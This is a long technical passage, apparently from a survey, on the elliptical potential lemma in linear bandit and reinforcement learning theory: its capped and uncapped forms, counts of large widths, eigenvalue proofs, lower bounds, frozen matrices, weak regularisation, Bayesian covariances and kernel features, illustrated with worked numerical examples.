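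The ellipsoid cannot keep growing at this rate. The squares of its half-axes add up to the trace of $\Lambda$, which increases by at most $L^2$ per round, and for a given trace the volume is largest when the ellipsoid is a ball. The volume is therefore at most of order $n^{d/2}$ for fixed $d$, $L$ and $\lambda$. A quantity that grows this slowly can only double about $\tfrac d2\log_2 n$ times, and each surprising vector uses up half a doubling. (The confidence ellipsoid, by contrast, shrinks as the determinant grows.)

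### One direction, 100 rounds

With $d = 1$, $\lambda = 1$ and $x_i = 1$ in every round, $\Lambda_{i-1} = i$ and the squared width is $1/i$. Over 100 rounds, the squared widths sum to

$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1{100} \approx 5.19,$$

and the bound is $2\log101 \approx 9.23$. Most of the gap comes from the factor 2, which the proof needs only for widths near 1. For small $u$, $\log(1+u)$ is almost equal to $u$. Since $u/\log(1+u)$ increases with $u$, the factor could be $1/\log2 \approx 1.44$ instead, which would lower the bound to 6.66.

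Regret depends on the sum of the widths themselves, without the squares. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality converts one into the other:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n w_i \le \sqrt{n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i^2}.$$

Here the widths sum to 18.6. The lemma's bound on the sum of squares gives an upper bound of $\sqrt{100\times9.23} \approx 30.4$ on this sum, and the true sum of squares would give 22.8. If the widths had all stayed at 1, they would have summed to 100.

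### The cap at 1

If the penalty is reduced to $\lambda = 0.01$, the first squared width is $1/0.01 = 100$, and the following ones are $1/1.01$, $1/2.01$ and so on. They sum to 105.2 over 100 rounds, which exceeds the bound of $2\log 10{,}001 \approx 18.4$, so the lemma would be false without the cap. The proof would fail because $u \le 2\log(1+u)$ does not hold once $u$ exceeds about 2.51. With the cap, the first round counts as 1 and the sum is 6.2.

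The cap is easy to overlook because many papers assume conditions under which it has no effect. Every eigenvalue of $\Lambda$ is at least $\lambda$, so a squared width is at most $L^2/\lambda$, and no width exceeds 1 if $\lambda \ge L^2$. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues state an uncapped version for $\lambda \ge \max(1, L^2)$, although their argument needs only $\lambda \ge L^2$. Li, Wang and Zhou (2019), in *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linearly Parameterized Bandits*, quote the lemma for "any vectors" with $\lambda = 1$ and no cap. A single vector of length 10 is a counterexample, since its squared width is 100 and the bound is 9.23. Their results are unaffected because their own feature vectors have length at most 1.

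For smaller penalties, *Heavy-Tailed Linear Bandits* (2025) drops the cap and multiplies the bound by the largest squared width if that is more than 1. In the example, this gives a bound of about 1,840, while the sum is 105.2. Because $u/\log(1+u)$ is increasing, the factor of 200 can be replaced by $100/\log101 \approx 21.7$, which lowers the bound to about 200.

Another way to avoid the cap is to measure each vector with the matrix that already includes it. The squared width is then $w_i^2/(1+w_i^2)$, which never reaches 1, and $u/(1+u) \le \log(1+u)$ for all $u \ge 0$. *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (2026) uses this to prove

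$$\sum_{i=1}^n x_i^\top\Lambda_i^{-1}x_i \le \log\frac{\det\Lambda_n}{\det\Lambda_0},$$

with neither a cap nor a factor of 2. For $\lambda = 0.01$, the left side is 5.17 and the right side is 9.21. The standard lemma follows from this version, because $\min(1,u)$ is at most $2u/(1+u)$. The same sum appeared in the confidence bound of Martinez-Taboada and colleagues, where the agent had to fix an upper limit $D$ on it in advance. An agent that knows $n$ can use $D = d\log(1+nL^2/(d\lambda))$.

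Both forms assume that $\Lambda$ includes every earlier vector. An agent that updates its matrix only occasionally needs a modified lemma. So does an agent with infinitely many features, because $d$ is then no longer a useful measure of size.

### How many widths can be large

Let $m$ be the number of rounds in which the width is at least 1. Each of these rounds contributes 1 to the capped sum, so the lemma implies that $m$ is at most $2d\log(1+nL^2/(d\lambda))$. This bound grows with $n$. In *Norm-Agnostic Linear Bandits*, Gales, Sethuraman and Jun (2022) prove a bound on $m$ that does not grow with $n$.

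Their idea is to build a second matrix $M$ from $\lambda I$ and only those $m$ vectors. Leaving out data can only increase a width, so each of the $m$ vectors still has a width of at least 1 relative to the part of $M$ that precedes it. Each one therefore at least doubles the determinant of $M$. Combining this with the trace bound gives

$$2^m\lambda^d \le \det M \le \Big(\lambda+\frac{mL^2}d\Big)^d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m \le \frac d{\log2}\,\log\!\Big(1+\frac{mL^2}{d\lambda}\Big).$$

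The number of rounds $n$ has disappeared, but $m$ is now on both sides. Write $A = d/\log2$ and $B = L^2/(d\lambda)$, so that $m \le A\log(1+Bm)$. If $m \le A$, then $m \le A\log(1+AB)$. If $m > A$, split the logarithm:

$$\log(1+Bm) = \log\frac m{2A} + \log\!\Big(\frac{2A}m+2AB\Big) \le \frac m{2A} - 1 + \log2 + \log(1+AB).$$

The inequality uses $\log z \le z-1$ on the first term and $A/m < 1$ on the second. Since $\log2 < 1$, multiplying by $A$ and moving $m/2$ to the left gives $m \le 2A\log(1+AB)$. In either case,

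$$m \le \frac{2d}{\log2}\,\log\!\Big(1+\frac{L^2}{\lambda\log2}\Big).$$

For small $\lambda$, this is of order $d\log(1/\lambda)$. Gales and colleagues credit the original form to an exercise in Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook and a similar earlier result to Russo and Van Roy (2013). *Bilinear Exponential Family of MDPs* (2022) extends the exercise from vectors to matrices and replaces the 2 with a 3.

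Discarding the other rounds can tighten the bound considerably. In two dimensions with unit vectors, $\lambda = 1$ and $n = 100$, the determinant of $\Lambda$ is at most $51^2 = 2{,}601$, so it can double at most 11 times, which allows up to 11 widths of 1 or more. The inequality for $m$ allows only 2, which the opponent in the earlier example achieved.

The dependence on $\log(1/\lambda)$ is also unavoidable. Suppose $\lambda = 0.01$ and the vectors all lie along one direction, with squares 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 0.64. Each square equals the value of $\Lambda$ just before that vector is added, so all seven widths are exactly 1. Repeating this along each of ten perpendicular axes produces 70 rounds of width 1. For $d = 10$, the inequality for $m$ allows at most 99 such rounds, and the closed formula allows 143.

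For a smaller threshold $\varepsilon$, each vector with width above $\varepsilon$ multiplies the determinant by at least $1+\varepsilon^2$. Replacing $\log 2$ with $\log(1+\varepsilon^2)$ in the proof then shows that the number of such vectors is at most of order $d/\varepsilon^2$, up to a logarithmic factor independent of $n$. Regret proofs use this count to limit the contribution of the few rounds with large widths, bounding the loss in each by its maximum, and apply the lemma to the remaining rounds.

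### From stochastic regression to bandits

The argument predates its use in reinforcement learning. Lai and Wei (1982), in *Least Squares Estimates in Stochastic Regression Models*, studied least squares when the features may depend on earlier outcomes, as when an engineer controls a machine while estimating how it responds. They proved that the estimate converges to the true parameter if the smallest eigenvalue of $\sum x_ix_i^\top$ tends to infinity and grows faster than the logarithm of the largest. This holds because the squared error is at most the squared noise term $\|z_n\|^2_{\Lambda_n^{-1}}$ divided by the smallest eigenvalue. The squared noise term grows at most like a sum of squared widths, which grows at most like the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue.

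Hamidi and Bayati (2021), in *The Elliptical Potential Lemma for General Distributions*, date the lemma to this paper, while Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues trace the idea to work by Lai and coauthors in 1979. The idea entered the bandit literature with Auer (2002), who bounded the widths in the LinRel algorithm by tracking how eigenvalues grow. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi used a determinant argument in their 2006 textbook to analyse online ridge regression. Dani, Hayes and Kakade (2008) and Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis (2010) applied essentially the same argument to linear bandits. By 2011, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had put the lemma into the form above, alongside a confidence radius that contains the same determinant.

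Hamidi and Bayati also give a Bayesian interpretation. If $\theta^\star$ has a Gaussian prior with covariance $\lambda^{-1}I$ and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, then $\Lambda^{-1}$ is the covariance of $\theta^\star$ given the data, and $w^2$ is the remaining variance of the prediction. Observing the outcome gives $\tfrac12\log(1+w^2)$ units of information about $\theta^\star$, and these amounts sum to half the logarithm of the determinant ratio.

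With other distributions, the true posterior covariance no longer equals $\Lambda^{-1}$ and can even increase. In an example from their paper, $\theta^\star$ is the success probability of an action and is almost certainly 0, but has a 3% chance of being 1/4 and a 1% chance of being 3/4. The prior variance is about 0.007. A single success rules out 0 and makes the other two values equally likely, so the variance rises to 1/16. (Hamidi and Bayati write 1/4, which is the standard deviation.)

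They prove that a version of the lemma still holds on average. If $\Gamma_i$ is the posterior covariance before round $i$, the noise variance is at most $\sigma^2$, and $\theta^\star$ and all the feature vectors have length at most 1, then

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^n x_i^\top\Gamma_ix_i \le 2\max(\sigma^2,1)\,\log\det(I+n\Gamma_1).$$

Unlike the original, this is a statement about probabilities, because the covariance now depends on the outcomes as well as on the vectors.

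### A proof through eigenvalues

Carpentier, Vernade and Abbasi-Yadkori (2020), in *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited*, replace the determinant identity with an argument about individual eigenvalues. It covers sums in which $\Lambda^{-1}$ has any positive power $p$. Let $\alpha_1(i) \ge \dots \ge \alpha_d(i)$ be the eigenvalues of $\Lambda_i$. By Weyl's inequality, adding $x_ix_i^\top$ cannot lower any of them. Since $x_ix_i^\top = \Lambda_i - \Lambda_{i-1}$,

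$$x_i^\top\Lambda_i^{-p}x_i = \mathrm{tr}\big(\Lambda_i^{-p}\Lambda_i\big) - \mathrm{tr}\big(\Lambda_i^{-p}\Lambda_{i-1}\big) \le \sum_{j=1}^d\frac{\alpha_j(i)-\alpha_j(i-1)}{\alpha_j(i)^p}.$$

The last step uses von Neumann's trace inequality. The trace of a product of two positive matrices is smallest when they have the same eigenvectors and the largest eigenvalue of one is paired with the smallest of the other. Pairing the eigenvalues of $\Lambda_i^{-p}$ and $\Lambda_{i-1}$ in this way gives the sum on the right.

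For a fixed $j$, each term is the area of a rectangle whose base runs from $\alpha_j(i-1)$ to $\alpha_j(i)$ and whose height is the value of $u^{-p}$ at the right end. Because $u^{-p}$ is decreasing, the rectangles lie under its curve, and therefore

$$\sum_{i=1}^n x_i^\top\Lambda_i^{-p}x_i \le \sum_{j=1}^d\int_\lambda^{\alpha_j(n)}u^{-p}\,du .$$

For $p = 1$, each integral is $\log(\alpha_j(n)/\lambda)$, and their sum is the logarithm of the determinant ratio. This is the same bound as before for the updated matrix. The logarithm thus comes from the area under $1/u$, and other powers behave differently. For $d = 1$, $\lambda = 1$ and $x_i = 1$:

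| Power $p$ | Sum, 100 rounds | Bound, 100 rounds | Sum, 10,000 rounds | Bound, 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 17.7 | 18.1 | 197.6 | 198.0 |
| 1 | 4.20 | 4.62 | 8.79 | 9.21 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

For $p > 1$ the total is at most $d/\big((p-1)\lambda^{p-1}\big)$, regardless of the number of rounds. In ridge regression, the case $p = 2$ bounds how much the estimate moves. Each observation moves the estimate by the prediction error times $\Lambda_i^{-1}x_i$, a vector with squared length $x_i^\top\Lambda_i^{-2}x_i$. If no prediction error exceeds $E$, the squared lengths of all the moves add up to at most $E^2d/\lambda$.

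Carpentier and colleagues have no application in mind for the other powers, but suggest that bandits with heavy-tailed or censored feedback might require them. They also show that, for $p > 1$, their order-$\sqrt n$ bound on the sum of the unsquared terms has the right dependence on $n$. The constant sequence $x_i = 1/\sqrt n$ in one dimension reaches that order.

### Whether the logarithm is necessary

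With $x_i = 1$ in every round, the squared widths sum to about $\log n$, so the logarithm in the lemma is unavoidable. However, the widths sum to less than $2\sqrt n$. The extra logarithmic factor in the bound on their sum comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which is exact only when all the widths are equal, whereas here they fall from 1 to $1/\sqrt n$.

Li, Wang and Zhou construct a sequence in which the widths are equal. If every squared width is $q$ and $\Lambda_0 = 1$, then $\Lambda_i = (1+q)^i$, so the vectors have to grow as $x_i^2 = q(1+q)^{i-1}$. They choose $q = \log n/(2n)$. Then $\Lambda_n$ is at most $\sqrt n$, so even the last vector has length less than 1 and the sequence is allowed. Its widths sum to

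$$n\sqrt q = \sqrt{\frac{n\log n}2},$$

which is within a factor of about two of the bound $\sqrt{2n\log(1+n)}$.

| Rounds | Sum of widths, $x_i = 1$ | Sum of widths, growing $x_i$ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.6 | 15.2 | 30.4 |
| 10,000 | 198.5 | 214.6 | 429.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,998.5 | 2,628 | 5,257 |

The growing sequence overtakes the constant one only after about 2,350 rounds, so the logarithm has little practical effect in short experiments.

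A regret proof that sums the widths and uses no other property of the vectors must therefore include a factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$. As Li, Wang and Zhou note, this is a limit on the proof method, not a lower bound on the regret of any algorithm. The error is at most $\beta$ times the width, and the actual loss may be much smaller. An algorithm may also never encounter vectors that grow in this way.

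They separately prove a lower bound for algorithms, using the same sequence to construct a difficult bandit problem. In the simplest case, the agent chooses between two actions in each of $T$ rounds, and the unknown parameter is $(\gamma, \tfrac12)$. In round $t$, one action has features $(z_t, 0)$ and an average reward of $z_t\gamma$, where $z_t$ is the growing sequence. The other has features $(0, 2cz_t)$ and an average reward of $z_tc$, where $c$ is the midpoint of an interval that contains $\gamma$. To pick the better action, the agent has to decide whether $\gamma$ is above or below $c$.

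Each time $1+\sum z_t^2$ has grown ninefold, the agent could have estimated $\gamma$ about three times as precisely. The problem then moves to an interval a third as long, so the question remains just as hard. Each wrong answer adds at least $\sqrt{\log T}/(36\sqrt T)$ to the regret, because the increase in $z_t$ makes up for the shorter interval. Any algorithm is wrong in at least a quarter of the rounds, averaged over the possible values of $\gamma$, so for some $\gamma$ its expected regret is at least $\sqrt{T\log T}/144$ when $T$ is large.

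Combining $d/2$ copies of this problem gives $2^{d/2}$ actions and a lower bound of order $d\sqrt{T\log T}$, provided $T \ge d^5$. The construction depends on features that change from round to round. In an ordinary bandit problem with $A$ fixed, unrelated actions, the algorithm MOSS has regret of order $\sqrt{AT}$, with no logarithmic factor.

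## Versions of the lemma for delayed updates, weak regularisation and infinite features

The standard lemma assumes that $\Lambda$ includes every earlier vector, but an agent that plans once per episode computes its widths from past episodes and keeps them fixed for the next $H$ steps. MatrixRL, for example, updates its pooled matrix only between episodes.

Suppose an episode consists of ten identical steps, with a single feature equal to 1, $\lambda = 1$ and no earlier data. If the agent updated $\Lambda$ after every step, the squared widths would be $1, \tfrac12, \dots, \tfrac1{10}$, which sum to 2.93. If $\Lambda$ is frozen until the episode ends, every squared width is 1 and the sum is 10. The determinant grows from 1 to 11 either way, so the standard bound on the sum is $2\log 11 \approx 4.80$, which the frozen widths exceed.

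### A matrix frozen for an episode

Let $\Lambda_k$ be the matrix at the start of episode $k$, and let $w_{k,h}$ be the width of the features $\phi_{k,h}$ at step $h$, measured with $\Lambda_k$. Yang and Wang prove that

$$\sum_{k=1}^K\sum_{h=1}^H\min(1,w_{k,h}^2) \le 2H\log\frac{\det\Lambda_{K+1}}{\det\Lambda_1}.$$

Their proof adds a whole episode to the determinant at once. With $v_h = \Lambda_k^{-1/2}\phi_{k,h}$,

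$$\det\Lambda_{k+1} = \det\Lambda_k\,\det\Big(I+\sum_{h=1}^H v_hv_h^\top\Big).$$

Let $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_d \ge 0$ be the eigenvalues of $\sum_h v_hv_h^\top$. They add up to its trace, which is $\sum_h w_{k,h}^2$. Multiplying out the product of the factors $1+\sigma_i$ gives 1, plus the sum of the $\sigma_i$, plus other terms that are not negative. Hence

$$\frac{\det\Lambda_{k+1}}{\det\Lambda_k} = \prod_{i=1}^d(1+\sigma_i) \ge 1+\sum_{h=1}^H w_{k,h}^2 .$$

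The right side is the average of the $H$ numbers $1+Hw_{k,h}^2$. An arithmetic mean is at least as large as the geometric mean, so

$$1+\sum_{h=1}^H w_{k,h}^2 \ge \prod_{h=1}^H(1+Hw_{k,h}^2)^{1/H} \ge \prod_{h=1}^H(1+w_{k,h}^2)^{1/H}.$$

Taking logarithms, summing over episodes and using $\min(1,u)\le2\log(1+u)$ completes the proof.

The last inequality is loose because it drops the $H$ inside the bracket. The function $\log(1+Hu)$ is concave in $u$ and rises from 0 at $u=0$ to $\log(1+H)$ at $u=1$, so it is at least $\min(1,u)\log(1+H)$. Keeping the $H$ therefore reduces the factor $2H$ to $H/\log(1+H)$. For the ten identical steps, this gives a bound of exactly 10, while the original factor gives 48.

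Kakade and colleagues avoid the factor by capping the total for each episode instead of each width:

$$\sum_{k=1}^K\min\Big(1,\sum_{h=1}^H w_{k,h}^2\Big) \le 2\log\frac{\det\Lambda_{K+1}}{\det\Lambda_1}.$$

This follows from the determinant inequality without the step that uses means. The episode length reappears in their regret analysis, where it is added to a multiple of the squared confidence radius rather than multiplying it.

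Few episodes can reach the cap. Each such episode at least doubles the determinant, and Gales and colleagues' argument for single vectors also works for whole episodes, with $HL^2$ in place of $L^2$. The number $m$ of these episodes is therefore at most $\frac{2d}{\log2}\log\big(1+\frac{HL^2}{\lambda\log2}\big)$, however large $K$ is. The individually capped squared widths sum to at most $mH$ plus twice the logarithm of the determinant ratio, so freezing the matrix adds only a term that stays bounded as $K$ grows. If the agent repeats the ten-step episode 100 times, the squared widths sum to 15.0 with the frozen matrix and 7.5 with the updated one. The first episode accounts for 7.1 of the difference.

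A larger penalty also removes the problem. *Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design* (2020), which studies agents that can revise their policy only a few times, proves an uncapped lemma for whole batches if each batch's squared widths under the starting matrix sum to at most 1. For unit vectors, $\lambda \ge H$ is enough. With $\lambda = 10$, the ten frozen squared widths sum to 1 and the updated ones to 0.72. However, the shrinkage part of the confidence radius is $\sqrt{10}$ times as large as with $\lambda = 1$.

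Jin and colleagues keep a separate matrix for each step of the episode. Each matrix gets one vector per episode, so the standard lemma applies unchanged. The $H$ bounds add up to about $2Hd\log K$, which is about what Yang and Wang's lemma gives for pooled data. Pooling therefore doesn't improve the bound under Yang and Wang's lemma, but it does under the capped version.

### Updating when the determinant doubles

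Under the determinant rule, an agent can also keep its policy for many episodes, recomputing it only when $\det\Lambda$ has at least doubled since the last computation.

To see why this is safe, let $\Lambda_{\text{old}}$ be the matrix at the last computation and $\Lambda$ the current one. The matrix $\Lambda_{\text{old}}^{-1/2}\Lambda\,\Lambda_{\text{old}}^{-1/2}$ has no eigenvalue below 1, because $\Lambda$ contains all the old data. The product of its eigenvalues is the determinant ratio, which is below 2 until the next update. No single eigenvalue can then exceed 2, and so for every $x$

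$$x^\top\Lambda_{\text{old}}^{-1}x \le 2\,x^\top\Lambda^{-1}x .$$

The old widths are at most $\sqrt2$ times the current ones, and the bound on the sum of their squares at most doubles. In the ten-step example, an agent that checks after every step recomputes when $\Lambda$ reaches 2, 4 and 8. Its squared widths are 1 once, $\tfrac12$ twice, $\tfrac14$ four times and $\tfrac18$ three times, which sum to 3.375.

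Each update doubles the determinant, which can grow by a factor of at most $(1+TL^2/(d\lambda))^d$ in $T$ steps. The number of updates is therefore at most

$$\frac d{\log2}\log\Big(1+\frac{TL^2}{d\lambda}\Big),$$

which is of order $d\log T$. A threshold of 4 would halve this number and let the widths be off by a factor of 2.

With a separate matrix for each step, the agent recomputes when any of the $H$ determinants has doubled. *Improved Regret for Differentially Private Exploration in Linear MDP* (2022) bounds the number of updates by $\frac{dH}{\log2}\log(1+\frac K{\lambda d})$. For $d = H = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, the bound is 665 updates in 1,000 episodes and 1,660 in a million.

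*A Provably Efficient Algorithm for Linear Markov Decision Process* (2021) calls the number of policy changes the global switching cost. The local switching cost instead counts every state and step at which the action changes, so a single policy change can make it infinite when there are infinitely many states. *Logarithmic Switching Cost in Reinforcement Learning beyond Linear MDPs* (2023) shows that, in a somewhat wider class of models, any algorithm with sublinear regret needs on the order of $dH$ policy changes in the worst case. The proof constructs a problem in which each deterministic policy acts like one arm of a bandit with about $dH$ arms, and the agent has to try them all. The determinant rule needs only a logarithmic factor more changes than this.

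Infrequent updates can also simplify the statistics. Hu, Chen and Huang (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, used a rare-switching value function to repair an error in the published version of their algorithm, and they credit He and colleagues with the technique. If an algorithm takes the minimum of all its past value estimates, the finite list needed to cover the possible results grows with the number of estimates, so fewer updates keep the list shorter. (Agents that share data can use the same determinant test to decide when to communicate.)

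### Weak regularisation

For small $\lambda$, the earlier uncapped lemma multiplies the whole bound by the largest squared width, so a few bad rounds inflate it for all later ones. Zhu, Duchi and Van Roy (2026), in *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit*, replace the multiplier with an added term. For vectors of length at most 1, any positive definite $\Lambda_0$ and any exponent $0 < p \le 1$,

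$$\sum_{i=1}^n w_i^{2p} \le 2^pn^{1-p}\Big(\log\frac{\det\Lambda_n}{\det\Lambda_0}\Big)^p + \frac3{2p}\Big(\mathrm{tr}\,\Lambda_0^{-p}-\mathrm{tr}\,\Lambda_n^{-p}\Big).$$

Setting $p = 1$ gives the sum of squared widths, and $p = \tfrac12$ gives the sum of the widths themselves. When $\Lambda_0 = \lambda I$, the added term is at most $3d/(2p\lambda^p)$, regardless of the number of rounds. (The powers in the lemma of Carpentier and colleagues apply to the matrix inside the width instead.)

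The proof treats large and small widths separately. If $w_i^2 \le 2$, then $w_i^2 \le 2\log(1+w_i^2)$, and the determinant argument works as before. If $w_i^2 > 2$, the observation greatly reduces the trace of $\Lambda^{-1}$. For $p = 1$, the Sherman–Morrison formula gives

$$\mathrm{tr}\,\Lambda_{i-1}^{-1}-\mathrm{tr}\,\Lambda_i^{-1} = \frac{\|\Lambda_{i-1}^{-1}x_i\|^2}{1+w_i^2} \ge \frac{w_i^4}{1+w_i^2} \ge \frac23w_i^2 .$$

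The first inequality holds because $w_i^2 = x_i^\top\Lambda_{i-1}^{-1}x_i$ is at most the length of $\Lambda_{i-1}^{-1}x_i$. The trace starts at $\mathrm{tr}\,\Lambda_0^{-1}$ and never becomes negative, so the large squared widths sum to at most $\tfrac32\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Lambda_0^{-1}$. For other exponents, Zhu and colleagues use a convexity argument and Hölder's inequality.

With one feature equal to 1 in every round and $\lambda = 0.01$, the bounds on the sum of widths are:

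| Rounds | Sum of widths | Bound with added term | Bound with multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28.5 | 72.6 | 429 |
| 10,000 | 208.5 | 555.6 | 5,257 |

The added term is close to the best possible. If $\Lambda_0$ is diagonal and the agent observes each coordinate axis once, the left side equals $\mathrm{tr}\,\Lambda_0^{-p}$.

Zhu and colleagues developed the lemma for a bandit problem in which the unknown parameter has a Gaussian prior with covariance $\Sigma_0$. The rewards have noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the action vectors have length at most $r$. After rescaling, the starting matrix is $\Lambda_0 = (\sigma^2/r^2)\,\Sigma_0^{-1}$, so a widely spread prior amounts to weak regularisation. The agent uses Thompson sampling, which draws a parameter from the posterior distribution and takes the best action for it. Its regret, averaged over the prior, is at most of order

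$$\sigma d\sqrt T + dr\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_0}$$

up to logarithms. An earlier bound by Kalkanli and Özgür was of order $d\sqrt{T(\sigma^2+r^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_0)}$, in which the spread of the prior multiplies $\sqrt T$. For $d = 10$, $\sigma = r = 1$, a prior variance of 100 in each direction and a million rounds, the earlier expression is about 316,000 and the new one about 10,300.

No algorithm can avoid the initial regret in general. Each reward gives information about only one direction, so for roughly the first $d$ rounds the agent has yet to learn about many others. Zhu and colleagues prove that if $\Sigma_0$ is a multiple of the identity and the actions include every vector of length $r$, every policy has regret of at least order $dr\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_0}$ once $T \ge d$. When the prior variance differs greatly between directions, their lower bound can fail to match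 the upper bound.

Measuring widths after the update also allows any $\lambda > 0$. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) uses this to bound a sum of terms $|x_k^\top u_k|$, where $u_k$ is a bounded vector. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, each term is at most $\|x_k\|_{\Lambda_k^{-1}}\|u_k\|_{\Lambda_k}$, where $\Lambda_k$ includes $x_k$. If the $x_k$ are unit vectors, the first factors sum to at most $\sqrt{dK\log(1+K/(d\lambda))}$ over $K$ rounds. The square of the second factor includes the current term $(x_k^\top u_k)^2$, which requires a separate bound.

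### Covariances that can grow

In all these versions, the feature vectors determine $\Lambda$. The posterior covariance $\Gamma_i$ in the general-distribution lemma of Hamidi and Bayati also depends on the outcomes and can grow, so there is no exact determinant identity to multiply over the rounds. They point out that an agent could keep choosing vectors along the directions where the variance has risen.

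On average, however, the covariance falls at least as much as the Gaussian formula predicts. For noise variance at most $\sigma^2$,

$$\mathbb E[\Gamma_{i+1}\mid\text{past}] \preceq \Gamma_i - \frac{\Gamma_ix_ix_i^\top\Gamma_i}{\sigma^2+x_i^\top\Gamma_ix_i},$$

where $A \preceq B$ means that $B-A$ has no negative eigenvalue. The posterior mean is the best possible estimate of the parameter given the outcome, so it is at least as accurate as the best estimate that is linear in the outcome. The right side bounds the error of that linear estimate.

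In the earlier example of an action that is almost certain never to succeed, a success raises the variance from 0.0073 to 0.0625 but has a probability of only 1.5%. A failure lowers the variance to 0.0028. The average variance after one trial is 0.0037, well below the formula's 0.0070.

The usual proof needs both this inequality and a limit on how much the determinant can change. That limit can fail because outcomes can make a posterior covariance collapse. For example, if a success probability is known to be either 0 or 1, one trial reveals it, and the logarithm of the variance drops to minus infinity. With $m$ rounds left, Hamidi and Bayati instead track $\log\det(I+m\Gamma)$, which stays finite in such a case.

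They prove by induction on $m$ that, for $\sigma \le 1$, the remaining squared widths have an expected sum of at most $2\log\det(I+m\Gamma)$. The current squared width is at most $2\log(1+x^\top\Gamma x)$, because the parameter and the features have length at most 1. Let $\Gamma'$ be the covariance after a Gaussian update with noise variance 1. Since the logarithm of the determinant is concave, Jensen's inequality bounds the expected sum over the later rounds by $2\log\det(I+(m-1)\Gamma')$. If $\Gamma$ is invertible, then $\Gamma'^{-1} = \Gamma^{-1}+xx^\top$, so

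$$\log(1+x^\top\Gamma x)+\log\det\big(I+(m-1)\Gamma'\big) = \log\det\Gamma+\log\det\big(\Gamma^{-1}+xx^\top+(m-1)I\big).$$

A vector of length at most 1 satisfies $xx^\top \preceq I$, so the right side is at most $\log\det(I+m\Gamma)$. A limiting argument covers non-invertible covariances.

The noise only has to have finite variance, but $\Gamma$ must be the covariance under the true prior. Hamidi and Bayati cite their earlier result that Thompson sampling with a slightly wrong prior can have linear regret for a number of rounds exponential in $d$.

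A covariance matrix can also shrink because the agent deliberately forgets, as it might in a changing environment. Suppose it multiplies the weight of all past data by $\nu < 1$ in each round but keeps the penalty at $\lambda$. For vectors of length at most 1, *Self-Concordant Analysis of Generalized Linear Bandits with Forgetting* (2020) gives a bound due to Russac and colleagues:

$$\sum_{i=1}^nw_i^2 \le 2\max\Big(1,\frac1\lambda\Big)\Big(\log\frac{\det\Lambda_n}{\lambda^d}+dn\log\frac1\nu\Big).$$

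The last term grows linearly with $n$. With one feature equal to 1, $\lambda = 1$ and $\nu = 0.99$, the matrix levels off at 101 and the squared width at about 0.0099. Each further round then adds about 0.0099 to the sum and about 0.020 to the bound.

### Infinitely many features

As $d$ grows, the standard bound $2d\log(1+nL^2/(d\lambda))$ approaches $2nL^2/\lambda$, which no longer guarantees that the widths shrink. This is unavoidable without further assumptions, because all the widths equal 1 when $\lambda = 1$ and every new unit vector is perpendicular to all earlier ones.

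The first half of the lemma does not involve $d$ and holds whenever the determinant ratio is finite. If the vectors span only $r$ dimensions, $r$ replaces $d$. *Provably Efficient UCB-type Algorithms For Learning Predictive State Representations* (2023) states such a version for a general cap $B$, bounding the sum of $\min(w_i^2,B)$ by $(1+B)\,r\log(1+n/\lambda)$.

More generally, the logarithm of the determinant ratio can itself serve as the measure of size. Kakade and colleagues define the maximum information gain as

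$$\mathcal I_n = \max\;\mathbb E\Big[\log\frac{\det\Lambda_n}{\det\Lambda_0}\Big],$$

where the maximum is over all algorithms that could have collected the data. Yang and Wang define an effective dimension for $\lambda = 1$ by dividing by a logarithm:

$$\tilde d = \max_{t\le T}\;\max_{x_1,\dots,x_t}\frac{\log\det(I+G)}{\log(1+t)}, \qquad G_{ij} = x_i^\top x_j .$$

The matrix $G$ has one row per observation, and $\det(I+G) = \det(I+\sum_ix_ix_i^\top)$ because the two matrices $G$ and $\sum_ix_ix_i^\top$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues. The agent therefore needs only inner products, which a known function called a kernel can supply without listing the features. The width of a new vector $x$ is also computable in this way:

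$$w^2 = x^\top x-g^\top(I+G)^{-1}g, \qquad g_i = x_i^\top x .$$

For one feature equal to 1 and one past observation, this gives $1-\tfrac12 = \tfrac12$, as before.

With finitely many features, both measures reduce to $d$ up to logarithmic factors. The trace argument gives $\mathcal I_n \le d\log(1+nL^2/(d\lambda))$. For unit vectors and $\lambda = 1$, it also gives $\tilde d \le d$, since $\log(1+t/d) \le \log(1+t)$. With $d = 10$, for example, the effective dimension is at most about 6.7 after 1,000 steps, and this bound approaches 10 as the number of steps grows.

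Infinitely many features can have a small effective dimension if most of them vary little. Suppose the square of the $j$-th feature never exceeds $2^{-j}$. The determinant of $\Lambda$ is at most the product of its diagonal entries, so for $\lambda = 1$

$$\log\det\Lambda_n \le \sum_{j=1}^\infty\log(1+n2^{-j}).$$

This is about 33 for 1,000 rounds and 133 for a million, which correspond to effective dimensions of at most 4.8 and 9.6. The squared widths over a million rounds therefore sum to at most 266.

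The information gain also limits how many widths can exceed 1. *Improved Regret Analysis in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2025) quotes a lemma by Flynn and Reeb that bounds their number by three times the information gain, which in that literature is half the logarithm of the determinant ratio. Each such round at least doubles the determinant, so the factor of three could be lowered to $2/\log 2 \approx 2.89$. Only these rounds matter for the count, so one can apply the bound again with the first result in place of the number of rounds $n$. For ten unit-length features, $\lambda = 1$ and a million rounds, the bound with factor three is 172 such rounds after the first application and 43 after the second.

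## How the summed widths bound regret

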